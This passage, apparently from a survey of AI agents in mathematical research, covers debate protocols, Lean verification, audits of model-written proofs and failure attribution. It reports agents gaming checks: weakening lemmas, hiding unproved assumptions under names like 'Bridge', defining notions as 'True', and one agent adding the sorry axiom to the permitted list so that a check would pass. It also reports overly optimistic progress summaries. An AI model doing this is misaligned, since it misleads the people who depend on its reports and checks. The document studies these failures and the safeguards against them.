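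Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still give a 0% chance that all ten are true. If the prover picks one subclaim and objects that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten, when the subclaim is true, and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average it gains nothing, so hiding the flaw does not help the prover.

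An estimator could also abuse this freedom by casting a little doubt on every part of a correct argument. To rule this out, the researchers assume that the argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ should be small. Their example is a literature review in which two thirds of the studies find that a drug works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

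Under this assumption, an honest prover that has the correct answers to its own subclaims is guaranteed at least a certain average reward, whatever the estimator does. If a prover often gives wrong answers, some estimator can always keep its average reward below that level without using too much more computation than the prover. This second guarantee holds even for unstable and obfuscated arguments. Therefore, if training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, the prover answers almost all questions correctly.

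These guarantees cover averages over many questions, so they don't show that the judge will be right about a particular one. The estimator's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so that number has to stay small. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's current authors found and corrected the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

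Mathematical proofs fit the stability assumption badly. If a theorem needs all ten of its subclaims and exactly one is false, the proof is certain to fail. Yet each subclaim may have only a 10% chance of being the false one. By the definition of ρ, its value must then be at least 10, the number of subclaims. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows like ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. An argument of 1,000 steps needs three rounds of ten subclaims, so with ρ = 10 it would take around 1,000 debates, no better than checking steps at random. With ρ = 4, it would take around 64.

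The protocol may therefore reject a correct proof that it can't distinguish from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recognise this and say that mathematical proofs are probably among the arguments that depend on every part. They suggest asking for formal proofs of the mathematical claims and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### When a verifier reads every step

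The obfuscated arguments problem arises because the judge sees only a small part of the argument. QED, Danus and Colosseum have a verifier read every step, so a flaw can't go unnoticed merely because nobody looked at it. In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras showed that an honest debater with limited computing power can always win if both sides write out their arguments in full. This makes the arguments long, but these systems already do most of that writing.

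Requiring a written proof also rules out the trick with the prime number. "There is no divisor between 61 and 89" is a claim without a proof, so a verifier should reject it even if it can't find the divisor. To get a false claim accepted, the prover has to write a justification that contains a mistake, which the verifier then has a chance to find.

If a verifier reads all 1,000 steps of a proof instead of 20, its chance of reading the one flawed step rises from 2% to 100%, but its chance of catching the flaw still depends on its error rate. Researchers usually measure that rate on proofs that nobody has revised to satisfy that verifier. After many rounds of revision, the remaining errors are the ones the verifier tends to miss, so its real error rate may be higher than the measured one.

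False alarms also make a real objection easier to dismiss. If a verifier wrongly objects to 1% of correct steps, it will raise about ten mistaken objections to a proof with 999 correct steps and one flawed step. After answering those ten successfully, the proof's author may treat the objection to the flawed step as another request for detail, and write a more convincing version of that step without correcting it.

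## What a formal proof settles and what people must still read

A language model that checks proofs may accept a more polished version of a mistake it rejected earlier. Lean's kernel applies fixed rules to each step, so polish makes no difference. A worker could use "n⁵ − n is always divisible by 4" only by deriving it completely, which is impossible because the claim is false.

This greatly reduces what people have to read. If Danus had written its matroid proof in Lean and the kernel had accepted it, nobody would need to read the 664 claims behind the theorem, or the plans and messages that led to them. A badly worded lemma would do no harm either, because later steps can use only what it literally states. Three things would remain to check:

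- The final statement means what its author intended.
- The definitions behind the statement describe the right objects and are not empty.
- The proof has no hidden gaps and uses no extra axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof.

As Gusev and Bernal Neira point out, the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. But they can be hard to read correctly.

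### A theorem that compiles and means something else

Every function in Lean must return a value for every input. The natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) contain no answer to 2 − 3, so Lean returns 0. Division by zero also gives 0. These conventions save authors from proving that a denominator isn't zero each time they write a fraction. They don't lead to contradictions, because rules such as x/x = 1 still require a proof that x is not zero. But they can change the meaning of a formula copied from a textbook.

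Like n⁵ − n, its negative n − n⁵ is not always divisible by 60. Yet Lean accepts this theorem:

```lean
theorem sixty (n : ℕ) : 60 ∣ n - n^5 := by
  have h : n ≤ n^5 := Nat.le_self_pow (by norm_num) n
  rw [Nat.sub_eq_zero_of_le h]
  exact dvd_zero 60
```

The symbol ℕ makes n a natural number, and Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 whenever the ordinary result would be negative. Since n⁵ is never smaller than n, the result of n − n⁵ is always 0, which is divisible by 60. The proof is correct and complete. With ℤ, which also includes the negative whole numbers, the statement would be false, because n = 2 gives −30. A reader who compared the formula with the prose symbol by symbol would find that they match.

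A definition can also make a statement trivially true. Gusev and Bernal Neira report a case from kinetic theory, which describes gases and plasmas through the statistics of their particles. One statement in a formalization by Joseph Miller referred to a class of test functions, but only the zero function met the definition of that class, so the statement held trivially. Lean accepted it, but a human review caught the problem.

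### Gaps that compile

A planner can use "sorry" to leave gaps in a Lean skeleton, but a finished proof must have no gaps. *SorryDB* (2026), a benchmark of unfinished theorems from real projects, explains that a successful build doesn't rule them out, because "sorry" is valid Lean code. Searching the file for the word is not enough either. Lean treats each gap as an axiom called `sorryAx`, and the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, even through other lemmas. Ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard axioms.

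In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran this command on every proof that compiled in their tests of three small proving models. One of them, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, had apparently solved 44 of the 659 problems in PutnamBench, but 19 of those proofs depended on sorryAx, which left 25. The usual search for "sorry" had missed all 19. The model's developers had already traced the problem to a command that looks for a usable theorem in the library and sometimes leaves a gap without declaring it.

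The 44 proofs came from a search method that splits problems into subgoals. When the same model wrote complete proofs directly, 8 of 18 failed the audit, almost the same share as with the search. The search found more real proofs and more false ones. Without the audit, it would have appeared to solve 26 more problems than direct writing, when it solved 15 more. Vamshi and Yang found no false proofs from the other two models.

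The list of axioms cannot reveal a shortcut in a definition, because the shortcut changes what the theorem states and leaves its proof complete. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a group of research agents in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through such shortcuts. Simple rules don't help much. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes an automatic translator whose output at first only had to compile, and in the first run all five files were empty. Porto then required at least one substantive declaration. A file then defined "congruent number", a notion from number theory, as the word "True". Later files had a correct definition but no theorem, or a gap inside a definition.

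The same thing can happen at a much larger scale. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), agents translated CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof of correctness, from another proof language into Lean. The first audit of the whole project found 1,091 statements that had become "True". It also found that the main file imported none of the translated modules, so the successful builds had not compiled any of them.

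A proof can also leave work undone openly, by making the missing result an assumption of the theorem. This is often legitimate, because research papers cite results that nobody has formalized yet. *KAPPA* (2026), a system that checks proofs in statistics papers, therefore has two verdicts for success. A result is "verified unconditionally" if the Lean proof covers the whole statement without assuming any outside results. If the proof takes a cited lemma as an assumption, the result is "verified conditionally", and the record lists the lemma and the step that uses it.

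### The proof behind MIP* = RE

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) records in unusual detail how such problems arise and how a team can deal with them. MIP\* = RE is a theorem about a referee with limited computing power who questions two provers. The provers cannot communicate, but they share entangled quantum particles. According to the theorem, the referee can use their answers to confirm a "yes" to any question in a very large class, which includes whether a given computer program ever stops.

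The proof of MIP* = RE relies on a test in which the referee asks the provers for values of a polynomial. Lu and colleagues formalized the theorem that provers who usually pass must be answering almost as if they had fixed a polynomial before hearing the questions. This theorem was worth formalizing because a gap in the analysis of an earlier version of the test had affected several papers, including the original proof.

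The work took 63 days and produced 126,367 lines of Lean in 337 files, all written by agents. A coordinator chose tasks whose prerequisites were ready, workers wrote the proofs, and review agents compared each change with the published paper. A shared dependency graph linked every claim in the paper to its Lean version. People set the goals, decided what to do when Lean and the paper disagreed, and checked the final statement and definitions.

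#### How the statements drifted

The kernel stopped agents from proving false lemmas, but it couldn't stop them from changing the lemmas. Lu and colleagues call this statement drift, and describe several forms of it:

- One lemma had to produce operators close to a given quantum measurement. An early version left out the closeness, and an agent proved it with an operator on an unrelated one-dimensional space.
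- The paper shows that two formulas give the same operator. An agent defined the operator by the second formula, so there was nothing left to prove. This went unnoticed for 29 days.
- Another lemma had to construct an object with certain properties. Its Lean version assumed that the object existed.

A weakened lemma in the middle of a proof can hide how much work remains, but it can't make the final theorem false, because later steps then lack something they need. On 29 April the only visible gap (a "sorry") was in the main theorem, yet 114 of the 283 target statements were unfinished. When the team restored the intended statements in May, the number of gaps rose from one to ten before it reached zero on 23 May. Departing from the intended statement is more dangerous in the final theorem, and an early version of that theorem assumed its own conclusion.

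Sometimes agents were stuck because the claim they were trying to prove was false. The agents had introduced some of these claims themselves, such as an inequality between two matrices that does not hold in general. Others came from the paper, which required a sampling parameter k to be at least md, where m is the number of variables and d limits the polynomial's degree. The proof needs k to be at least 400md. The paper also allowed k = 0 when d = 0, which makes the error bound zero, so the theorem would imply that provers agree perfectly even when they are imperfect.

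In Danus, the coordinator judges whether a failed attempt is evidence against the method or the statement. Lu and colleagues had people decide what to do when the paper being formalized might be wrong. The agent wrote 25 notes, each giving the paper's claim, the obstacle and a proposed correction, and the supervisors chose whether to correct the paper or repair the Lean version. A Lean proof therefore doesn't show that the prose proof was right, since the two may differ where the prose was wrong.

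#### Rules that had to change

Agents kept finding new ways to satisfy the checks without finishing the mathematics. Between mid-April and mid-May, the team merged 74 changes to its instructions, review prompts and automatic checks. One new program looked for assumptions that resembled a theorem's conclusion. Another searched the main theorems for words such as "Bridge" and "Package", which agents had used in the names of unproved assumptions.

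The second program, run later on old versions of the project, flags 63 statements in the version from 6 May. On 11 May, passing this check became a condition for merging changes, and the number of flagged statements fell to zero that day. One of the underlying lemmas remained unproved for another eight days, but as a visible gap instead of a hidden assumption. An agent could evade a search for names by choosing different ones, so review agents continued to compare the statements with the paper.

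The agents could also propose changes to the rules. To stop them from loosening a rule for their own benefit, the system always loaded the review prompt from a protected copy of the project, so a proposed edit could not affect its own review.

The list of permitted axioms did not have the same protection. On 20 May an agent was repairing a change that had failed the axiom check because a lemma still contained a "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. The agent added the placeholder's axiom to the permitted list, so the check passed and would also have accepted other proofs containing a "sorry". An audit found the edit 14 minutes later. The team restored the list and an agent proved the lemma, so the weaker check never reached the main version. Lu and colleagues recorded no other case of this kind.

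One of the people who wrote the original paper on the test checked the final theorem's main statement and the corrections, and reviewed the definitions with the team, down to Lean's basic notions. The team later exported the theorem and all the definitions behind it to a single file that depends only on Mathlib, Lean's main library. Outsiders can read that file instead of the whole project, and a separate program confirms that the project proves exactly the statement in it. Thomas Vidick has since used the project to complete a formal proof of MIP* = RE itself.

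### Translating Lean back into prose

Prove2Me, the platform where Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, prevents drift by storing statements and proofs separately. Once a statement is published, nobody can edit it. A submitted proof must match the statement exactly and contain no "sorry" or new axiom (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Prove2Me*). An agent that thinks a statement is false can submit a proof of its negation.

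People check only each project's main theorem, the definitions behind it and a few lemmas that mark the stages of the proof. The person in charge must confirm each of these statements individually, and a moderator reviews the project before it opens. Agents can then add any number of other lemmas without a human check.

Many mathematicians cannot read Lean, so a separate agent translates each core statement back into ordinary mathematics. The agent sees the Lean code and its definitions but not the original source, so it can't fill in what the author probably meant. A person then compares the translation with the source. In one example about writing factorials as products, the agent reported that the statement includes n = 0 and that Lean allows division by zero, but that the denominator is never zero. For the theorem about 60, a good translation would mention that the subtraction stops at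 0.

Formal statements need to be checked against the original mathematics. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found only about 43% of proved statements faithful to their source. Even when a translation is accurate, a person or a model may still have to notice what follows from it.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) reports a worthless Lean statement that passed a back-translation test and that every model judging it directly rated as faithful. The statement came from a reference work on special functions and concerned the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The source lists the zeros in one quarter of the plane by their distance from the origin. The Lean version assumed a list of the same zeros with steadily increasing real parts, and no such list exists. Lean accepted the proof because anything follows from an impossible assumption.

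### Mechanical checks and human gates

A program caught the error by replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and running the proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory. Mei and Douglas combine this vacuity check with two others. In the semantic check, models compare the Lean statement with the source, both directly and through a back-translation. In the numerical check, a program evaluates the formula at sample points.

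The numerical check can find errors in the source as well as in the translation. One textbook-style claim gave a bound on how well a sum approximates a function. The Lean version was faithful, so all the models approved it, but the bound fails for eˣ near zero. In Beyond Compilation, a benchmark of graduate-level statements, the check flagged 41 that the benchmark labels correct, and experts found defects in all of them.

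The table compares the combined method, a single model acting as judge, and LeanScorer, which has a model judge each part of a statement separately. The first figure in each cell is the share of accepted statements that were wrong, and the second is the share of correct statements that the method flagged.

| Method | Special functions | Beyond Compilation | ProofNet (undergraduate) |
|---|---|---|---|
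| Mei and Douglas | 4.8% / 45.1% | 1.9% / 38.4% | 9.2% / 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% / 17.6% | 4.4% / 11.4% | 14.8% / 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.0% / 12.1% | 9.2% / 3.3% | 21.4% / 0.6% |
| LeanScorer | 10.8% / 54.4% | 4.0% / 31.4% | 12.6% / 27.6% |

A method that rejects a statement whenever any of its checks fails will accept fewer wrong statements and flag more correct ones. Strictness can't be the whole explanation, because on special functions LeanScorer flagged even more correct statements and still accepted twice the share of wrong ones. But the special-function set comes from Mei and Douglas's own project and includes errors the project had made before, which probably favours checks designed around those errors.

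The mechanical checks also have limits. Testing a theorem at sample points rarely reveals that it covers too small a range of numbers, and a program cannot evaluate most limits or infinite sums this way. The full vacuity check needs a finished proof, which two of the three test sets don't have.

Mei and Douglas therefore require every statement either to pass the checks at each stage or to be listed with the reason it failed. They introduced these checks because an agent working alone may get stuck on one problem or skip it without reporting that. A second agent fixes simple mistakes in the listed statements, such as a wrong sign convention, and sends the corrected statements through the checks again. Only a person can approve a statement that still fails, for example because the reference work has a misprint. The high rate of false alarms is tolerable as long as the second agent can resolve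 most of them.

### What formalization costs now

Before agents could write Lean, a large formalization took specialists months or years. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a community project that checked a theorem of Peter Scholze, took about 18 months. Chen and colleagues describe recent projects with tens of thousands of agents and five-figure budgets. One group of agents formalized a 500-page combinatorics textbook in about a week. The Lean stage of the Navier–Stokes run took 17 hours.

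Lu and colleagues formalized a second component of MIP* = RE with GPT-6 Astra. They report that the work took 298.5 hours and 13.7 billion tokens, and the result is 118,732 lines long. At $50 per million tokens, the rate behind Willison's estimate for the Navier–Stokes run, this would cost about $685,000. The actual cost was probably far lower, because that rate is for text the model writes, and agents on a large project mostly reread existing text, which is much cheaper.

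Human time is harder to reduce. Mei and Douglas needed two person-months for about 1,000 entries of their reference work, or roughly 20 minutes per entry. Their project has stated 1,326 of the work's 8,833 numbered equations in Lean and proved 1,142 of them, but only 641 have passed the checks on their meaning. At least 501 statements therefore have a complete Lean proof but no confirmation that they state the right thing.

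Readers have more to check when the library lacks definitions that a theorem needs. People review every addition to Mathlib carefully, which makes it reliable but slow to expand, and much of research mathematics is still missing. Lu and colleagues had to build several tools of quantum information theory themselves, including ways to measure the distance between two quantum measurements. When a final theorem uses such definitions, its readers have to check them too, whereas many people have already used and corrected the ones in Mathlib.

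## How people audit the agents' record and the finished proof

Reading all 2.7 million messages from the Navier–Stokes run at 30 seconds each would take one person 22,500 hours, or about 11 working years at about 2,000 hours a year. The messages are only a small part of the record. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words, which would take more than 3,000 working years to read at 250 words a minute.

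Lean checked the proof, so nobody has to read this record to trust the theorem. People may still read such a record to redirect a project while it is running, find out why an attempt failed, or learn where an idea came from. Danus and the AI co-mathematician write only informal proofs, so somebody still has to judge their mathematics. In practice, people start with something much shorter than the record, such as a progress report or a finished paper.

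### Summaries that run ahead of the proof

Liu and colleagues found that models summarise their progress too optimistically unless told not to. A model may call an argument "essentially complete" when it still depends on one unproved assumption. Suppose a worker has proved that if n⁵ − n is always divisible by 4, then it is always divisible by 60. A summary might then describe divisibility by 60 as nearly proved, with only divisibility by 4 left to show. A mathematician who read this would probably let the workers continue, even though n⁵ − n is not always divisible by 4. Conditional facts of this kind formed a cluster in the fact graph of Danus's matroid run, and the final proof never used them.

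In Danus, a separate agent writes the progress reports, and it sees only the problem and the accepted facts. It must not estimate progress as a number, such as "90% done". It may call a result proved only if an accepted fact settles it and no assumption remains open. Otherwise it has to describe the result as weaker. Liu and colleagues don't measure how much these rules help. Even with the rules, a report may not reveal that a run is proving the wrong statement, because every fact in it may be correct.

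The AI co-mathematician makes it easier to trace a summary back to the record. Each line of work produces a paper with margin notes showing where claims came from. In the moving sofa example, a note might record that the user suggested a way to rule out cases and that a starting bound of 2.2195 came from a particular paper. Links lead to the agents' own files. The system also highlights passages that the reviewer agents could not agree on, and the paper has to explain how the research went as well as what it found.

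One early user, Gergely Bérczi, was working on conjectures about the coefficients in an expansion. A margin note drew his attention to a key insight, and he then asked the system about it. The notes also make the document look less finished. Zheng and colleagues intended this because they had noticed that mathematicians tend to associate good typesetting with careful reasoning, while a language model can typeset a wrong proof perfectly. However, the highlighting only shows where reviewers objected, so an error that they all missed is not highlighted.

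### Errors where checked facts meet

A finished paper can be wrong even if every fact behind it is right. Suppose Danus has accepted two facts, that n⁵ − n is divisible by 15 for every n and that it is divisible by 4 for every odd n. A draft might shorten these to "n⁵ − n is divisible by 15 and by 4, and therefore by 60". This leaves out the condition that n is odd, so the conclusion is false for n = 2.

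Liu and colleagues repeatedly saw errors of this kind. The results and the overall approach were correct, but the reasoning failed where the draft had compressed several facts into one. Phrases like "it suffices to show" cause similar errors, because they introduce a step that no worker submitted to the verifier.

This is why Danus has its verifier check the whole manuscript again. If the manuscript is too long for that, the coordinator splits it into parts, each of which leads to one main result and states the earlier results it uses. If the manuscript asserts a result in place of its proof, the coordinator restores the full proof from the graph.

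The table lists the errors that Liu and colleagues describe in three of their runs, including some that arose before the writing stage.

| Run | Error | Caught by |
|---|---|---|
| Singularities in families of spaces | The draft misstated a key lemma, though the facts behind it were correct | The verifier |
| Singularities in families of spaces | Danus misread "dimension at least 3" in a cited paper as "dimension greater than 3" | A human expert |
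| Singularities and vector fields | The proof used a wrong definition of "nilpotent" from a published paper | Human experts |
| Matroids | Rewriting the facts as continuous prose introduced new errors | The verifier |
| Matroids | The paper built an object with fractions where the problem asked for whole numbers | Human experts |
| Matroids | The proof of one lemma was incomplete | The human authors |

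The verifier caught mistakes it could find by checking the draft's mathematics against the accepted facts. Most of the errors people caught required comparing the draft with the original question or a cited paper. The incomplete lemma is an exception, since the gap was in the argument itself and the verifier could have noticed it.

Danus's misreading of a dimension shows why people need access to the agents' record. Danus reported that it had proved everything except one case. The report was accurate but didn't explain why Danus was stuck on that case. An expert examined the run and found that Danus had been unable to get the source file of the cited paper and had misread a symbol in the PDF. Once the expert pointed this out, Danus completed the proof.

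### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

That expert had to work out by hand where the run had gone wrong. Researchers are trying to automate this task, which they call failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Researchers usually report agent accuracy, the share of failures for which a method identifies the right agent, and step accuracy, the share for which it identifies the exact step. Finding the step is harder because the same agent may act many times in one run.

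*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual benchmark, Who&When, which contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper's best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Results have improved since then. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model mark suspicious steps and draw a graph of which steps led to which others. The model uses this graph to pick a step that probably caused the failure. It then estimates how much closer the run would have come to the right answer if each neighbouring step had been corrected.

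The method is much less accurate on longer runs. Its best step accuracy was 53.2% on automatically generated runs, which average about nine steps, and 24.1% on runs from hand-built systems, which average about 52. A random guess would be right about one time in nine on the short runs and one time in fifty on the long ones, so even at 24.1% the method is getting useful information from the record. But that accuracy is far too low for anyone to rely on the answer without reading further.

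*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a more recent method, which identified the step that caused the failure more accurately than the methods it was tested against on both kinds of run. All the methods still found it much harder to identify the step than to name the agent responsible.

An approximate answer can still save a person time. *DeFA* (2026) reports that a simple method, in which a model reads a run one step at a time, finds the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases but comes within three steps in about 60%. The misses can be much larger on long runs. In tests with a small model, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found many guesses more than 30 steps off.

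The Who&When tasks involve finding information on websites and general reasoning. They have known answers, and none requires a mathematical proof. Wang and colleagues give their method the correct answer, which nobody has for an open problem. A newer and much larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the altered run only if it failed. They therefore know which step caused the failure, but inserted errors may differ from those agents make on their own.

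Some failures may not have a single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that people can reasonably disagree about which step caused a failure, and collects several annotators' explanations instead of one official answer. In the example above, one person might blame the worker who claimed divisibility by 4 after testing only odd numbers, while another might blame the worker who had computed 2⁵ − 2 = 30 but didn't mention it.

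Proofs are easier to audit in some ways. An auditor can recognise a false claim without knowing how the run ended, and a dependency graph shows every result that depends on it. The graph helped Danus remove the facts affected by the wrong definition once experts had found it. But many mathematical runs fail because no agent had the right idea, and those runs may have no mistaken step to find.

### The audit of OpenAI's ten results

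The most detailed public audit of model-produced mathematics covers ten results that OpenAI published together on August 1, 2026. An internal model produced the arguments. People prepared the written chapters with a model's help, and the model then formalised the results in Lean.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, looked at what reviewers had established by late August. They read 18 assessments of individual chapters, along with the public Lean files and later research, but did not recheck all ten proofs. Every chapter had at least one assessment, but three had only one.

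The assessments varied in depth, so Sienicki and Sienicki separated four possible outcomes:

- A confirmed error requires a false statement, an invalid step, a violated assumption or a counterexample.
- An unresolved gap is a necessary step without enough justification for someone else to check it.
- An omission in the writing is a missing derivation that a reader can supply without changing the claim.
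- Verification is incomplete when the reviewer has not checked a step closely enough to judge it either way.

The reviewers confirmed no substantive errors in any of the main results. They did find lesser problems, such as an omission in the writing of Chapter 10, where the proof of one lemma calls a calculation "direct" instead of showing the steps. One reviewer of Chapter 1 recalculated the central constant and got the same value, but did not rederive all the estimates. The reviewers of Chapter 2 recommended that specialists look more closely at two parts of the argument.

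#### An objection that was wrong

Chapter 6 concerns what happens when players play many copies of a quantum game at once. An early review by Sienicki and Sienicki themselves reported an apparently serious mistake in one lemma, where a condition seemed to refer to the probability of success when it should have referred to failure. The original document did refer to failure, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which meant "not".

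The objection made sense for the altered formula, which may have had a counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. They recommend keeping withdrawn objections on record with the reason, so that readers can see why the assessment changed. After Danus's misread dimension, this is a second case in which a PDF changed the meaning of a single symbol, and here it misled the checkers.

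#### What remained unchecked

The most serious reservations concern Chapter 8, which proves an inequality about the volume of certain convex shapes. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and another asked for major revisions because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to check independently. Neither found an error, but Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter's verification as incomplete because of these reservations.

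These reservations concern the written proof, which a person should be able to follow without the Lean version. They don't put the theorem in serious doubt, because OpenAI's Lean files list no unproved gaps in the main results of any chapter. Readers still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the published theorem.

Later research supports some of the results in other ways. A stronger version of the theorem in Chapter 7 has appeared, and it implies the original if both use the same definitions and assumptions. In a later paper, another mathematician independently found a counterexample to the conjecture disproved in Chapter 4, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper gives only one pair of groups, so it confirms that the conjecture is false but doesn't confirm the infinite family of counterexamples in OpenAI's theorem.

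The audit is less independent than its title suggests. The people who wrote it also organised the review project, wrote some of the assessments and used AI to help write the article. They count a report as human-accountable even if a model did most of the analysis, provided a person then checked and adopted it. The archive doesn't always show how a report was produced. The 18 documents are therefore good evidence that people looked for errors in every chapter, but they aren't 18 independent human checks.

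### A proof published before its audit was finished

A mathematician can also help later reviewers by stating exactly what has not been checked. Tianle Liu (2026) gives an unusually full account of this in *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps*. Kac's walk starts from a fixed rotation in n dimensions. At each step it picks two coordinate axes at random and turns the plane they span by a random angle. The paper proves that the number of steps needed to make the result almost indistinguishable from a completely random rotation grows in proportion to n², which removes a logarithmic factor from the best earlier bound.

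Liu worked with Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, for about three days to find and organise the proof, and spent about one more day repairing and checking it. Parallel agents worked on limited subproblems and tried to find faults in one another's arguments. Some proposed lemmas were too strong, and Liu removed them after the search found counterexamples. A collaborator later used Claude Opus 5 for two further audits.

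The paper treats agreement among agents, or a successful audit by a model, as a reason to check further and not as proof. Liu checked the theorem's statement, the sources, the overall structure and the main reductions, but had not finished checking every technical argument line by line. The paper therefore calls itself a preliminary proof report and invites corrections. It also includes a table of the main stages, with what each depends on and where to find it.

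These disclosures help a reviewer decide where to start, though they don't make the proof more likely to be correct. The long technical arguments have had the least human attention. Without the disclosures, many readers might assume that the author had verified every line of the roughly 90-page paper, as authors traditionally do.

The account of the three-day search is less exact, and Liu describes it as a reconstruction. A log that the harness kept automatically would be more reliable, although someone would still have to select the useful parts.

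### Why failed attempts are worth keeping

A proof that fails review can contain the main idea of a correct one. For example, Marc Lackenby repaired a rejected proof with the AI co-mathematician. His question came from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. One can describe a group by generators and a list of relations between them. Lackenby asked whether every finite group has a finite description in which removing any one relation makes the group infinite.

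The agents began with a computer search for descriptions that lack this property, and found two. They worked out a general method for producing more, but recognised that this did not answer the question, because a group can have many descriptions and only one needs to have the property. A reviewer agent later proposed the strategy for a proof, but the first proof built on it had a gap.

Lackenby saw from the reviewer's objection how to complete what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy". Once the gap was filled, he generalised the result, added examples and sent the paper back for a final review, which found two minor problems.

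The objection was useful because the system had kept it with the failed proof. The strategy might have been lost if the system had deleted the draft, and without the objection Lackenby would have had to find the gap himself and might have missed it. He also had the expertise to see that the gap could be filled, and he thinks the system works best for people who know the area.

A failed attempt can also save time by showing that an approach doesn't work. Another early user, Semon Rezchikov, said he could easily have spent a week on an idea that the system helped him rule out. But it isn't practical to read every failure. One Danus run, on curves that follow the layers of a foliation, recorded 239 failed paths and 63 accepted facts. A short note on where and why each attempt stopped would let a mathematician decide which ones to read.

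### How long checking takes

According to Liu and colleagues, experts usually needed one or two weeks to check a result that Danus had found in one or two days. If a system finished a result every two working days and an expert needed ten to check each one, five experts would have to work full time to keep up. Danus's verifier reduces this work by rejecting many bad arguments before experts see them, but the experts' check still takes longer than the search.

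Zheng and colleagues describe the same imbalance. Their system can draft a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, but an expert may need days to verify it. They worry about the effect on journals, whose referees are mostly unpaid. Agents can catch algebra slips and missing citations but, according to Zheng and colleagues, are still poor judges of whether a result is deep or important.

Gusev and Bernal Neira faced a larger backlog after they let groups of agents work on several fields for a few weeks. The agents produced material for 45 possible papers and eight experimental programmes. If we assume that each takes three working days to review, one person would need more than seven months to review all 53. A long paper would probably take more than three days.

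Agents did some of the auditing themselves. In one project they first claimed certified lower bounds for 269 of 289 test problems in optimisation. Agents later audited the program that checked the certificates and found that it had accepted steps it should have rejected. They repaired the program and rechecked the old certificates, which left 188 accepted bounds. New runs raised the number to 203. None of the rejected bounds turned out to be false, but their certificates did not prove them. The agents had kept the old records, so people can follow how the claim changed.

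Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest that experts check a random sample of the claims that agents have accepted, publish the error rate and repeat this whenever the models change. Checking a sample is much faster than checking every claim, but it gives only a rough estimate. Checking ten of their 53 items would take about six weeks. If all ten were sound, up to 12 of the 53 could still be faulty, at 95% confidence.

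Sampling works better for a collection of separate results than for one long proof. If one paper in a collection is wrong, the others may still be useful, but one wrong lemma can invalidate a theorem. An expert checking a single proof would probably do better to choose what to read than to sample at random, and could start with the lemmas on which most others depend, the places where the draft combines several facts, and the steps that the author reports as unchecked.

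### Where the ideas came from

A paper with a correct proof can still mislead readers about what is new. The reviewers of Chapter 5 in OpenAI's collection thought the mathematics was very likely correct but questioned how the chapter described its originality. The general methods already existed, and the new part was a construction that made them work for a particular problem. Someone who knows the literature can settle such a question by comparing the proof with earlier papers.

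Finding out whether a model has used unpublished work is harder. In the matroid run, Liu and colleagues withheld Ronnie Cheng's paper from Danus and ran the experiment before the paper was public.

No such separation existed for the Navier–Stokes proof. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of learning about his progress with Levent Alpöge and adopting their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this and said the company's model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means. The full Navier–Stokes proof, however, used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. This is weak evidence of copying, because both teams could build on the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

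OpenAI stated that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the company also says that its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts.

The agents' record could partly answer this question, since it should show which documents the agents opened and what the staff told them. OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster and Alpöge see all the prompts. But the record can't show what a model learned during training. An outside auditor would need access to the training data for that, and would still struggle to trace one idea in a proof to a particular source. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) notes that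 researchers now have to decide whether they can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished discoveries.
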